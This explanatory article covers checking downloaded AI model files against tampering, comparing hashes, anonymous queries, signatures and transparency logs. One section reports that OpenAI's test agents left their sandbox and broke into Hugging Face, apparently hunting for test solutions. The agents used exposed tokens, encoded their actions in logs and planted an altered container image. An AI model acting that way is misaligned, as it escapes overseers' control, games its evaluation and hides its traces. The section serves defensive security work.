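An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can upload the altered file as a new version. The registry computes B correctly and lists it everywhere. The user's earlier record has A, but the mismatch isn't suspicious because A belongs to an older commit and a new version should have a new hash. Only an out-of-band hash for the new version would help, and the real publisher hasn't made one because they didn't release this version. The user therefore finds no out-of-band hash, but many genuine releases lack one too.

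Finally, someone may alter the model at the publisher before the upload. The publisher then gives out B in good faith, and outsiders have no hash of the intended version to compare it with.

| Compromise | Registry's hash | Several networks | Out-of-band hash | Hash recorded earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored file altered only | detects | detects | detects | detects |
| File and listed hash altered for everyone | misses | misses | detects | detects, for the same commit |
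| File and listed hash altered for selected users | misses | detects if a vantage point is outside the selection | detects | detects, for the same commit |
| Publisher's account taken over, "new version" released | misses | misses | detects only if the publisher gives out a hash for every version | can't distinguish it from an update |
| Publisher compromised before upload | misses | misses | misses | none exists for this version |

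An attacker who controls the registry's database can get the same result as an account takeover by adding a commit in the publisher's name. Users who stay on the old commit and have recorded its hashes are still protected, but everyone who follows `main` gets the altered version.

The out-of-band hash does best in the table, but users often can't get one. Mistral's documentation, for example, has none for its current models. A hash recorded earlier works in nearly the same cases and takes about a minute to compute when the model is downloaded, so it is probably more useful for most people.

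### How an attacker inside the registry can select victims

Besides the network address, a registry receives the user's access token, which identifies the account, and usually the name and version of the download program. An attacker inside the registry could use any of these to decide who gets the altered file.

Suppose the attacker serves B only to requests made with one company's access token. An employee sets up vantage points in five countries and gives all of them that token. All five receive B, so the check passes, even though the vantage points share no provider, route or DNS resolver. A query without the token would have returned A.

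The download should therefore go exactly as usual, with the usual account and program, and the queries should resemble it as little as possible. Besides the network, a user can vary:

- **The account.** At least one query should use no token. Some models are available only to people who have logged in and accepted a licence, and for these the user can ask someone at another organisation to look up the hash.
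- **The program.** A web browser or a simple command-line tool can fetch the same listing as the Python client.
- **The time.** A query next week may return a different answer from one today.

One query that differs from the download in every respect may be enough to reveal the swap. If the hash it returns doesn't match the user's file, the user can change one thing at a time to find out what the selection depends on.

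The timing of the queries matters because a swap can be very short, as with the diffusers flaw that Infosecurity Magazine reported. If five vantage points all query the registry on the hour, a ten-minute swap has a one in six chance of appearing in their records. If their hourly queries are staggered 12 minutes apart, the chance rises to five in six.

Repeating the comparison a few days after the download can also reveal a brief swap that no vantage point recorded, because the user's altered copy stops matching the listing once the attacker restores the registry's records. If the attacker worked through the publisher's account, the altered file has its own commit, and the listing for that commit may still match the user's copy. In that case, the user can check whether a later commit quickly reversed the change.

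### What anonymous queries add

An attacker may also learn to recognise the vantage points. If the same five servers query the registry about the same models every hour, the attacker can include them in the selection and give them B, so that the user sees five matching answers while the publisher and everyone else get A.

*Safety in Numbers* (Gunn, Allison and Abbott, 2016) compares this problem to a phone book printed by a dishonest company. A careful subscriber checks that the book lists their correct number, but the company could print the correct number in that copy and a false one in others. The paper proposes hiding who is asking, so that the company doesn't know which copy the subscriber will get and can't print a special one for them.

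They designed the method for directories of encryption keys. Applied to a model, it has five steps:

1. At an agreed time, the user and the publisher each request the listing of the same file at the same commit, through an anonymising network such as Tor.
2. The registry answers both requests.
3. They repeat this *M* times.
4. The user raises a public alarm if the *M* answers are not all the same.
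5. The publisher raises a public alarm if any answer differs from the hash of the genuine file.

The registry can deceive the user without raising an alarm only if it sends B to the user and A to the publisher in every round. It can't distinguish their requests, so it guesses correctly half the time, and the chance of *M* correct guesses in a row is 2^−*M*.

More participants make the attack harder. With *N* people, including the publisher, the attacker's best plan is to deceive just one. In the first round, B must go to anyone except the publisher, which has a probability of (*N* − 1)/*N*. In each of the remaining *M* − 1 rounds, B must go to the same person again, with a probability of 1/*N*. The product is

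P(undetected) = (*N* − 1)/*N*^*M*.

The table gives some values.

| People querying | Rounds | Chance of an undetected deception |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.098% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.0099% |

These figures assume perfect anonymity. In a two-page version from 2017, Gunn, Allison and Abbott multiply the result by (1 + ε)^*M*, where ε measures how often the anonymising network fails. If ε is 0.1, the chance for two people and ten rounds rises from 0.098% to about 0.25%.

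The method does not stop a registry from giving B to everyone. All the users would then receive the same answer, and only the publisher could see that it is wrong. Because the queries are anonymous, an attacker must either deceive everyone, including the publisher, or give inconsistent answers that somebody will probably notice. If the publisher never checks, the attacker can give everyone B, and the users' comparisons will not detect it.

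This is a good reason for publishers to check their own listings, which takes little effort. They have the original files, so they don't need an outside reference, and checking anonymously keeps the attacker from singling them out for a correct answer. The registry doesn't need to cooperate or know about the check. Gunn and colleagues mention that earlier work on a system called DetecTor included the same suggestion for server operators.

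Tor passes requests on almost immediately, so anyone who can watch the whole network can match users to requests by their timing. Regular queries are also easy to link, so Gunn and colleagues' program sends each one at a random moment within an agreed time window. The requests must look the same, with the same program settings and no access token, so this method can't check models that require a login.

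Nobody appears to have published an account of using the full method for AI models, and most users won't arrange timed rounds with a publisher. In a simpler, more realistic version, the publisher checks its listings through Tor at random times, and users look up the hash through Tor before they trust a download. This version loses the exact guarantee but keeps the main benefit, since the attacker still doesn't know whether an anonymous query comes from the publisher.

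### Why new releases are the hardest case

Nobody outside the publisher can have recorded a new version's hash before its release. A user who followed all the earlier advice, pinning a commit and keeping a manifest on another machine, loses that protection by moving to the new version.

The user can at least narrow down what needs checking. If an update to Qwen3-8B changes only the tokenizer configuration, the hashes of the other fourteen files still match the user's earlier record. The user can then compare the old and new configuration as text. A changed chat template needs especially careful reading, because Fogel and colleagues needed to change only the template.

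New weights are harder to assess, because nobody can read them for signs of tampering. One clue is whether the publisher had a reason to change them. New weights for a year-old model are suspicious if neither the publisher's website nor any other source outside the registry mentions them. A large release with a press announcement is more likely to be genuine, but if the announcement doesn't include a hash, the file could still have been swapped after the upload.

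The wait required by the quorum rule helps only if somebody discovers the attack before the wait ends. The publisher has the best chance of doing so because it knows what it uploaded and when. An abandoned model has no publisher watching it, so a long wait provides much less assurance.

Conversions often have neither kind of independent reference. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's own investigators used a conversion to analyse the July 2026 attack on the company. It was `nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4`, a quantized version of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The original is in the account `zai-org`, whose hashes don't apply to Nvidia's files. Nvidia is a large company and could publish its own hashes through other channels. But when a volunteer converts a model on the day of its release, the user often has only the registry's hash and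 must decide whether to trust the volunteer.

### Routes into a publisher's repository

An attacker with write access to the publisher's repository can release a false version without breaking into the registry. People sometimes give that access away by accident.

Access tokens are a common weak point. A token is a string of characters that lets a program act for an account, and some owners leave theirs in public files. OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion by its own AI agents describes two such finds. In May 2026, agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a new repository. On 10 July, an agent found fourteen more credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access.

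If one of those accounts had belonged to the publisher of a popular model, the agents could have uploaded a new version with a valid listing. OpenAI doesn't report that they did. On another service, which OpenAI doesn't name, an agent used exposed credentials to add a new tag to an existing repository of container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run). Users request images by tag, so this is close to adding a new version of somebody else's model.

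An attacker can also take over an abandoned account name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of an organisation called DentalAI, which publishes a model called toothfAIry and later deletes its Hugging Face account. Somebody else registers the same name and uploads an altered model under the old address, and programs that still refer to that address download it. The example appears to be hypothetical, but loading models by name does have this weakness.

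A pinned commit helps here, because an honest registry should reject a request for a commit that the new repository doesn't contain. A recorded hash also exposes the change. An out-of-band hash may be harder to find, because an organisation that has deleted its account may have closed its website too. If its domain name has expired, the attacker could register that as well and publish a matching hash there.

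### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities when agents running on two of them left the isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to look for solutions to the test. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July they

- ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets
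- gained administrator-level access to one group of connected servers
- downloaded four private code repositories
- modified a private source repository and proposed the change for inclusion, though nobody merged or released it.

The intruders also wrote to public dataset repositories. Because they had this much access to the registry, it matters exactly what Hugging Face checked afterwards.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, states that the company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It makes a stronger claim about the company's container images and published software packages, which it says were "verified clean".

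Verifying a package means comparing it with a known good version. According to noze, the images and packages matched their expected digests (hashes), and a review found no unauthorised changes in the source code. Hugging Face therefore used essentially the same check as a cautious user would. The agents had gained write access to source code, so the value of this check depends on where the expected digests came from. A match would be strong evidence that the files were unaltered if the digests were stored where the agents could not change them.

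"No evidence of tampering" is weaker because it depends on what the investigators could see. Hugging Face worked largely from records of the agents' actions, many of which the agents had encoded. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that the investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. A search of the same logs for altered models could have missed something for the same reason.

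News reports can easily blur this difference. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported in a single sentence that there was no evidence of tampering with models or the software supply chain. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* reported the two claims separately.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions. According to the summary, the agents accessed five customer datasets, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. This is firmer than the wording of 16 July.

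The firmer wording doesn't come with a description of how Hugging Face checked the models. The July disclosure has none, and noze's account of the later report mentions matching digests only for images and packages. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls the company's conclusions "bounded findings". For example, Hugging Face found no database writes from the servers it examined, which doesn't rule out writes from any servers it didn't examine.

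Outside reviews haven't established whether the files on Hugging Face still match what publishers uploaded. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and their report concentrates on how the agents worked together.

Still, the agents probably didn't alter a public model. They seem to have wanted test solutions, and changing a model's weights wouldn't have helped them get those. OpenAI's chronology of the intrusion also mentions no such change. But the argument about motive wouldn't apply to an intrusion by a group that wanted to distribute altered models.

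Hugging Face could determine whether stored files were altered by hashing them all and comparing the hashes with a backup of its records from before the intrusion. The work looks manageable. If the 1.8 million GGUF files that Fogel and colleagues counted average 5 GB, which is only a guess, they take up 9 petabytes. One processor hashing 330 MB per second would take about 316 days, and a thousand would take under eight hours.

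Comparing hashes across networks during the intrusion would have missed any change that reached every user. Dubach puts the time inside Hugging Face's systems at about two and a half days, so a swap that ended with the intrusion would have failed the three-day quorum rule from the earlier example, but one that stayed in place afterwards would eventually have passed.

Earlier records are much more useful here. A user who wanted to check a model in August could have drawn on several:

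- their own copy from June, or a company backup
- a Git clone of the model's repository from June, even one without the weights, because its pointers contain the SHA-256 of every large file
- an old version of LocalAI's list, for the models it includes
- the listing on ModelScope, if the publisher had uploaded the model there as well
- the publisher's own hash, if there was one.

Infosecurity Magazine quotes Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig, who advises companies to back up model weights as carefully as databases. Such a backup also gives the company a genuine file to restore if the hashes differ.

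Pointers are small enough for one person to store those for a large part of the registry. The pointers for 10,000 popular models with ten large files each would take up about 13 MB. Anyone who had saved them in June could have compared them with the current listings in an afternoon, then downloaded a sample of the files to check that the stored data matched too. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

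One substitution in the incident did succeed. An agent placed an altered container image, under the name of a trusted one, in OpenAI's cache for its research computers. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job downloaded or ran it. Comparing the cached image's hash with the one at the original source would have shown a mismatch, because the agent had changed only OpenAI's copy.

The records from June would not help check models first released on the weekend of the intrusion. But a publisher who uploaded a model that weekend still has the original files and can compare their hashes with those Hugging Face lists today.

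## What signatures and public logs add to a published hash

A published hash covers one version of one file and doesn't show who computed it. Every new release needs a new hash, and an attacker who has taken over the publisher's registry account can post an altered file with a matching hash.

A digital signature addresses this with a pair of matching keys. The publisher signs releases with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. Once users have the publisher's public key, they can use it to check every later release, including one that came out an hour ago. An attacker who can upload to the publisher's repository but doesn't have the private key can't produce a valid signature.

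### How a signed manifest works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing a whole model release at once. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, one signature covers a list of all the files. The publisher runs a program that

1. hashes every file in the release
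2. writes a manifest with the path and hash of each file
3. signs the manifest with the private key
4. saves the manifest and the signature together in a separate file, by default `model.sig`.

Signing doesn't change the model files, so the publisher can put the signature file next to them on any registry. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program that most users of the format would run, checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with the manifest. This takes about as long as comparing plain hashes, because nearly all the work is the hashing.

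Suppose a release consists of a configuration file with hash C, a chat template with hash T and a weight file with hash W. The publisher signs the list C, T, W. The table shows what happens when an attacker interferes and the user checks with the publisher's real public key.

| The attacker | Signature on the manifest | Files compared with the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| alters the template | valid | mismatch |
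| alters the template and its hash in the manifest | invalid | match |
| does the same and signs the new manifest with another key | invalid | match |
| deletes the configuration file | valid | mismatch |
| swaps in the template from last year's signed release | valid | mismatch |
| puts back the whole of last year's release with its signature | valid | match |

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) tests the deletion on one of IBM's Granite models. The program accepts the signed model, then fails with "Signature mismatch" after `config.json` is deleted. Red Hat also explains that the list is signed instead of each file because someone could otherwise combine files from different releases, and every signature would still be valid.

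The check does not catch the case in the last row. The publisher signed last year's release, so the check succeeds even if the publisher has since withdrawn it because of a flaw. To detect this, the user has to know which version they should have received.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from another industry group, suggests computing one root hash over the whole manifest, so that other documents can refer to the release by a single value. A publisher could print that value in the release announcement, and it would cover the small files too.

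### Getting the right key

The signature file can contain the public key or certificate needed to check it. A program that simply used that key would accept the third attack in the table, because the attacker would include their own. Sigstore's program therefore requires the user to supply the expected key or identity, and its documentation explains that verification has "no sensible defaults". With a key, the command is:

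```
model_signing verify key example-model --signature model.sig --public_key key.pub
```

The user still has to get `key.pub` from a trustworthy source, but one key can cover all of a publisher's models and versions. Someone relying on out-of-band hashes would have needed new ones after each of the eighteen changes to Qwen3-8B.

Newer signing tools mostly leave users to work out how to get the key the first time. PGP, an older signing system, is notorious for how hard its keys are to distribute. In a message to the oss-security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) suggests that PGP has this reputation partly because its developers try to solve the problem, whereas the developers of newer tools have given up on it.

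NVIDIA signs its models in NGC, its own registry, but its instructions have users get the key for checking the signature from NGC too. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model and signature from NGC, then the certificate containing the key from an NGC address. An attacker who controls all three responses can sign an altered model with a new key and send a matching certificate, and the verification will succeed.

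A user can fix most of this by saving the certificate and rejecting any other. An attack then succeeds only if it is already under way when the user first fetches the certificate. The certificate is also a single small file, so it is easy to compare across several networks or with a colleague's older copy.

Signing prevents a compromised registry from altering a model undetected only if the publisher signs before uploading, and the user gets the key from outside the registry and rejects the model without a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of such tampering holds only under these conditions. Relying on a "Signed" badge on the registry's website doesn't meet them, because an attacker who controls the website can display the badge on any model.

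### Stolen identities and missing signatures

A thief who copies a private key can sign altered models until users learn of the theft and stop trusting the key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure for models:

1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated build system can identify itself instead.
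2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate for that identity, valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
4. The publisher uploads the model together with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

The user then checks for an expected identity, such as an email address and the provider that vouches for it, instead of a key. Anyone with an account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so one under an unfamiliar identity is very weak evidence that the file is genuine.

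With no key to copy, an attacker has to take over the publisher's login or, for an automated build, the repository that contains the build instructions. The resulting signature is valid, and the user can't distinguish it from the publisher's own.

Keeping the signing identity separate from the registry account still helps. The Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found in July 2026 wouldn't by themselves have let the agents sign a model as a Google or GitHub user.

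A prototype at Kaggle, Google's registry, omits this separation for convenience. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the registry signs each model automatically during the upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, so authors don't have to do anything new. But if someone takes over an author's account, the models they upload are signed automatically too. An attacker inside the registry's login system could probably sign as any author. The signature therefore mainly protects against changes made after the upload.

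The attacker can also delete the signature file. If the user's software treats an unsigned model as normal, it raises no alarm. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that every model must pass before a company uses it. The gate quarantines a model with insufficient evidence and records what is missing, so that a person can decide whether to allow it. They haven't yet tested how many harmless models it would quarantine.

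That number could be large, because many publishers don't sign. A more workable rule is to keep a list of publishers who sign and reject any unsigned release from them. An attacker then gains nothing by deleting the signature, and the user can still download models from other publishers.

### How a transparency log works

Rekor is a transparency log, a public record to which the operator can add entries but from which nobody can remove or change one without detection. It is built as a tree of hashes. Take a log with four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values, the log computes

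h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), R₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

The root, R₄, depends on all four entries. The log's operator signs R₄ together with the number of entries, and the result is called a checkpoint.

A user can confirm that entry 3 is in the log without the other entries. The log sends h₄ and h₁₂, which make up an inclusion proof. The user hashes their own copy of entry 3 to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with R₄. Proofs grow very slowly as the log grows. A log with an entry for each of the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face would need about 21 hashes per proof, or 672 bytes.

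Now the log adds two entries, with the combined hash h₅₆. The new root is R₆ = H(R₄ ‖ h₅₆). A user who saved R₄ asks for h₅₆, which serves as a consistency proof, then computes H(R₄ ‖ h₅₆) and compares the result with R₆. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first four entries, nobody could find a value of h₅₆ that would make the two match.

The log helps a publisher discover that a thief has signed a model in their name, though it doesn't prevent the signing. If Sigstore's verification program requires proof of a log entry, the thief has to add one under the publisher's identity. The publisher can search the log for that identity and is the person best able to recognise a release they didn't make. This works even if the thief sends the altered model to only one company and everyone else, including the publisher, still downloads the genuine file.

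Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns, however, that a log is much less useful if nobody monitors it. The security firm has been preparing its program rekor-monitor for general use. The program checks that the log remains consistent and notifies publishers when their identity appears in a new entry. Anyone with a GitHub repository can run it there. Trail of Bits named a hosted service with email-style subscriptions as a possible next step.

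Rekor's entries have timestamps, so a user could give the publisher time to react by refusing any release that has been in the log for less than three days. This resembles the quorum duration of Perspectives, but the user doesn't have to run vantage points to collect the history.

Only Sigstore's own signing method uses the log automatically. The OMS format also allows ordinary keys and certificates, and a user who follows NVIDIA's instructions checks a certificate without consulting any log.

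### Go's checksum database

The programming language Go has used a public log of plain hashes, called the checksum database, since 2019. Go programs rely on modules, packages of code that other people publish, mostly on sites like GitHub. When a project first uses a module version, the `go` command looks up the version's hash in the log. According to The Go Blog, the command checks an inclusion proof and a consistency proof before it adds the hash to the project's own list.

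*Proposal: Secure the Public Go Module Ecosystem* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) defines a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets, so module authors don't need keys. If the log has no entry for a version, the database server fetches the module and records its hash. After that, even the author can't change that version without causing an error.

If an attacker has already altered a version when the server first fetches it, the log records the altered code's hash, and everyone gets the same bad module. The author can still check the log and see the unexpected version there. Go treats a missing answer from the database as an error and stops the download, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the check by blocking the connection.

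Cox and Valsorda also considered something close to a comparison across notaries, in which three or five organisations would each run a server and the `go` command would accept a hash if a majority agreed. They rejected this because it would cost more and wouldn't reveal a successful attack. They thought an attacker might secretly compromise a majority of the servers if the target were valuable enough, and use them very selectively. The same attacker would leave a permanent record in a log.

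The design would suit model registries. A server could record the hash of every file at every new commit without any work from publishers. The hashes for 1.8 million files take up less than 60 MB. The log would also cover conversions made by volunteers, who are the least likely to manage signing keys.

### Forked logs and witnesses

Log checks assume that everyone sees the same log. An attacker who controls the log's server can show the victim a version with an entry for the altered model and show everyone else a version without it. Each version passes its own inclusion and consistency proofs. Google writes that Sigstore's public log "ensures that split-view attacks are not possible". That claim is too strong, because the proofs alone can't rule out such an attack.

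The attack is hard to keep up. The `go` command saves the latest checkpoint it has seen and stops with an error if a later one is inconsistent. The attacker must therefore show the victim the false version at every future visit and never show it to anybody else. A single mistake gives the victim two contradictory checkpoints, both signed by the operator, which prove the fraud. Users can also reach Go's database through another organisation's proxy, in which case the attacker has to recognise the victim behind it.

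Comparing checkpoints from several networks detects a fork directly, and one comparison covers every entry in the log. Independent servers called witnesses automate this. Each witness signs a checkpoint only if it is consistent with all those it signed before. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but detecting forks takes several. The user's program accepts a checkpoint only if at least *q* of *M* witnesses have signed it.

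The protection this gives is easy to calculate. To get two conflicting checkpoints accepted, an attacker needs *q* signatures on each. Two groups of *q* witnesses drawn from *M* must share at least

2*q* − *M*

members, and an honest witness never signs both. With 15 witnesses and a quorum of 10, at least five would have to be dishonest or under the attacker's control. With a quorum of 7 the formula gives a negative number, so the attacker might not need any, provided they can show each half of the witnesses a different version.

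As with vantage points, the number of witnesses means little if one party controls them all. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 small hardware witnesses held by different custodians, but one team, TrustFabric, operates them all. According to the page, more independent operators would make the network stronger.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a counting error in sigstore-go, a library for checking Sigstore signatures. A user could require entries from several logs, but the library counted entries instead of operators, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement. Version 1.2.0 fixed this.

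Witnesses also don't examine the entries. If a thief logs an altered model under the publisher's name, every witness will sign the checkpoint, and it is up to the publisher to notice the false entry.

Witnessing for model signatures is still at an early stage. When Sigstore released a new version of its log in October 2025, it promised built-in witnessing "soon" and expected users to switch to the new version (*Rekor v2 GA*). Sigstore now says its public service will keep the older Rekor v1 as the default for the foreseeable future. IPng, an independent operator, lists a testing and a staging witness in operation and a production witness under construction (*Certificate Transparency*). A witness benefits a user only if the verification program requires its signature.

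### Who signs models

Signing has spread faster for software packages than for models. According to Sigstore, the Mac package manager Homebrew adopted Sigstore signatures in May 2024. The main Python registry, PyPI, followed in November 2024, and the Java registry Maven Central in January 2025. These are the dates when each service began to support signatures, and most of its packages may still be unsigned.

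Among model registries, NGC has gone furthest with signing. NVIDIA says it has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025, although Sigstore's list gives July. NVIDIA's post illustrates the "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that the copy came from NVIDIA. To check that it matches Meta's release, a user needs a hash or signature from Meta.

Kaggle's support for the format is less clear. OpenSSF says it integrated the format into Kaggle, but on the same page describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face as a hope in April 2025, and Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced it since. Publishers can still upload a signature file to Hugging Face like any other file. The checking program was still alpha software at version 1.1.1 in October 2025, according to its package page.

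The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance, which its governing board approved in September 2025, recommends that publishers sign a model as soon as training ends and again when they publish it. Signing twice would expose an insider who alters the model in between. The guidance recommends that users check the signer's identity against a written policy, then verify the files after downloading them and again just before loading them. It also asks registries to verify signatures and consider rejecting uploads that contain files not listed in the manifest.

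### When a plain hash is the better choice

A plain hash needs no key, no account and no cooperation from the publisher. A colleague, a web archive or a company's own backup can supply one even if the model's author knows nothing about signing. *Securing the Software Supply Chain* explains that Go's database was likewise designed to protect users without extra work for authors, such as managing keys.

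Checking a signature also requires more software that the user has to trust. NVIDIA recommends first comparing the SHA-256 of the downloaded model-signing package with an expected value to confirm that the package is genuine.

For a release the user already has, a recorded hash is a stricter check than a signature, because only one file matches the hash, while anyone who holds the signing key, including a thief, can produce a valid signature for any file. A user who has verified a signed release can therefore record its hashes the same day. If someone later steals the key and replaces that release, the new signature will be valid, but the hashes won't match.
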